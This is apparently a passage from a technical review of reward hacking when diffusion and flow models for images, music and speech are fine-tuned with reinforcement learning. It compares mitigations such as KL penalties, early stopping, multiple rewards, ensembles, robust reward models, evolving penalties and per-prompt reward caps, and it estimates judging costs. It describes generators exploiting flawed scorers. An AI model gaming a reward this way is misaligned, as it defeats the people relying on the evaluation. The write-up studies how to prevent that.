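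There is less evidence for sound effects and music. *Resonate* used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 but reports no run without it. All the DiffusionNFT runs in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* had a small penalty for drifting from the original generator, but the longer Music Flamingo run still got worse on outside evaluators.

Early stopping needs fewer resources and has some support in music, since the earlier checkpoints of that run did better. But that comparison was made after the fact and didn't test a stopping rule. Early stopping also can't add information that the reward lacks.

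### Several rewards, ensembles and analysers

Adding a reward for a different quality makes it harder to raise the total reward by sacrificing that quality. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to GenEval, a reward that checks for the requested objects and their number or colour, their image generators produced richer scenes. Faults still appeared with long enough training, so they recommend early stopping even with several rewards.

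Some of that delay may come from slower learning. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations on CLIP, HPS and GenEval together. Joint training achieved 66 per cent of the CLIP gain from training on CLIP alone, and the equivalent figures were 73 per cent for HPS and 93 per cent for GenEval. They compared the severity of the faults at equal rewards for the KL penalty but not for joint training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rewards correcting each other.

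Extra rewards also don't help with faults that none of the rewards detect. Hong and colleagues still found distorted objects when they combined HPS with an object detector. In audio, adding rewards has prevented some declines in quality, such as the unsteady tempo in *MR-FlowDPO*. Only image studies have found that using several rewards delays reward hacking.

An ensemble combines several scorers of the same quality, so a clip that fools one of three equally weighted scorers gets only a third of the false gain. If $k$ scorers have equally large errors with correlation $c$, the error variance of their average, relative to a single scorer's, is

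$$c+\frac{1-c}{k}$$

Averaging three scorers reduces the error variance by 53 per cent when the correlation between their errors is $c = 0.2$, but by only 13 per cent when $c = 0.8$. Three CLAP checkpoints therefore make a poor ensemble, because their errors tend to be highly correlated.

In the most relevant test, again on speech, Asonitis and colleagues found that an equally weighted combination of metrics resisted the collapse that single scores caused and tended to improve the generator. Calibrating a combination on listeners' choices made it a better evaluator, but that improvement did not carry over well to other collections of clean speech. A team that calibrates its own ensemble should therefore use clips from the generator it plans to train. The study measured speech quality, so it does not show that an ensemble protects adherence to a text prompt.

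Another approach is to improve the reward model itself. *RRPO* (2025) did this for emotional speech and had 20 listeners rate the results.

| Speech generator | Emotion rating | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Ordinary reward model | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| More robust reward model | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The ordinary reward model improved emotion ratings and may have reduced naturalness, though the 95 per cent margin of 0.13 on naturalness makes that uncertain. The robust version scored higher on both. These results are encouraging because the ratings come from people, but the task differs from generating sound that matches a description.

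*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* adds penalties as new faults appear. A language model looks for suspicious patterns in the generator's outputs and proposes a penalty only if it finds evidence of a pattern in at least two groups of outputs. It found 20 such patterns in a clinical-counselling task. An audio version would need a judge that can detect and describe unfamiliar faults in sound, which current judges may not do reliably.

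Dedicated analysers are the better-supported reward for tempo, key and instruments, because training on them improved those attributes far more than training on a judge's rubric did. A different analyser should be used to check the result.

### Limits that differ by prompt

Ba and colleagues estimate a separate limit for each prompt, because prompts differ in how high a good image can score. They generate 50 images with the original model, score them with several rewards and keep the Pareto frontier, which is the set of images that no other image beats on one reward without scoring lower on another. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those on the frontier, using optimal transport to match scores to frontier points so that the total squared distance stays small.

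Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also compares new images with examples of how each reward tends to fail. If it detects a failure, the system removes that reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The system removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving only ICT and HP. In a separate test on 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5 per cent of the time.

The table gives the share of images that beat or lost to the original generator's on several scores at once.

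| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rewards, one target for all prompts | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-specific limits, weighted sum | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Prompt-specific limits alone changed little. Most of the improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as optimal transport, removing the weak rewards, or a later stage that lets scores rise above the first frontier. The first column also favours the full method, because ICT and HP are the rewards it kept. Still, the full method does seem to produce better images, since human annotators preferred them to the original generator's 76.3 per cent of the time and to the weighted-sum version's 73.1 per cent.

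Prompt-specific limits and automatic removal of a failing reward have been tested only on images. A simple audio version would cap each prompt's reward at the highest score among 50 clips from the original generator. If that score were 0.46, a clip scoring 0.52 would receive a reward of 0.46. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 50 is about 2.2 standard deviations above the prompt's average. TangoFlux's average CLAP score probably rose by nearly four standard deviations, so the cap would have limited its training considerably, including any real improvement beyond the best of the 50 clips. The cap would also be too high if the best-scoring clip had exploited the reward.

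### What the judging costs

Online training needs a score for every new clip. With the 1,000 steps and 24 clips per prompt of *Resonate*, and an assumed 32 prompts per step, a GRPO run needs

$$1{,}000 \times 32 \times 24 = 768{,}000$$

judgments. Asking seven separate questions about each clip raises the total to 5,376,000. If one judgment took a tenth of a second on one processor, the first run would need about 21 hours of judging and the second about 149. For comparison, listening once to 768,000 ten-second clips would take a person 2,133 hours.

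The runs in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* were smaller.

| Run | Judgments with one question | Judgments with seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with the assumed 32 prompts per step | 768,000 | 5,376,000 |
| DPO, six clips for each of 4,416 captions | 26,496 | 185,472 |
| DiffusionNFT, 125 updates of 32 clips | 4,000 | 28,000 |

The researchers asked for all seven ratings at once when they built the DPO pairs, and used separate questions only for DiffusionNFT. They used only open models because they could not afford commercial ones at this scale.

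The judge needs to answer the question about order only for clips that contain all the requested events. If 40 per cent of clips do, the GRPO run needs 1,075,200 judgments instead of the 1,536,000 that two questions per clip would take. A judge that processes the audio once and reuses the result for later questions should reduce the computation further.

Monitoring a run by scoring two clips for each of 200 held-out prompts at 20 checks takes 8,000 judgments, about 1 per cent of the one-question total. A team can therefore use a larger and slower judge as its held-out scorer, even if that judge would be impractical as the reward.
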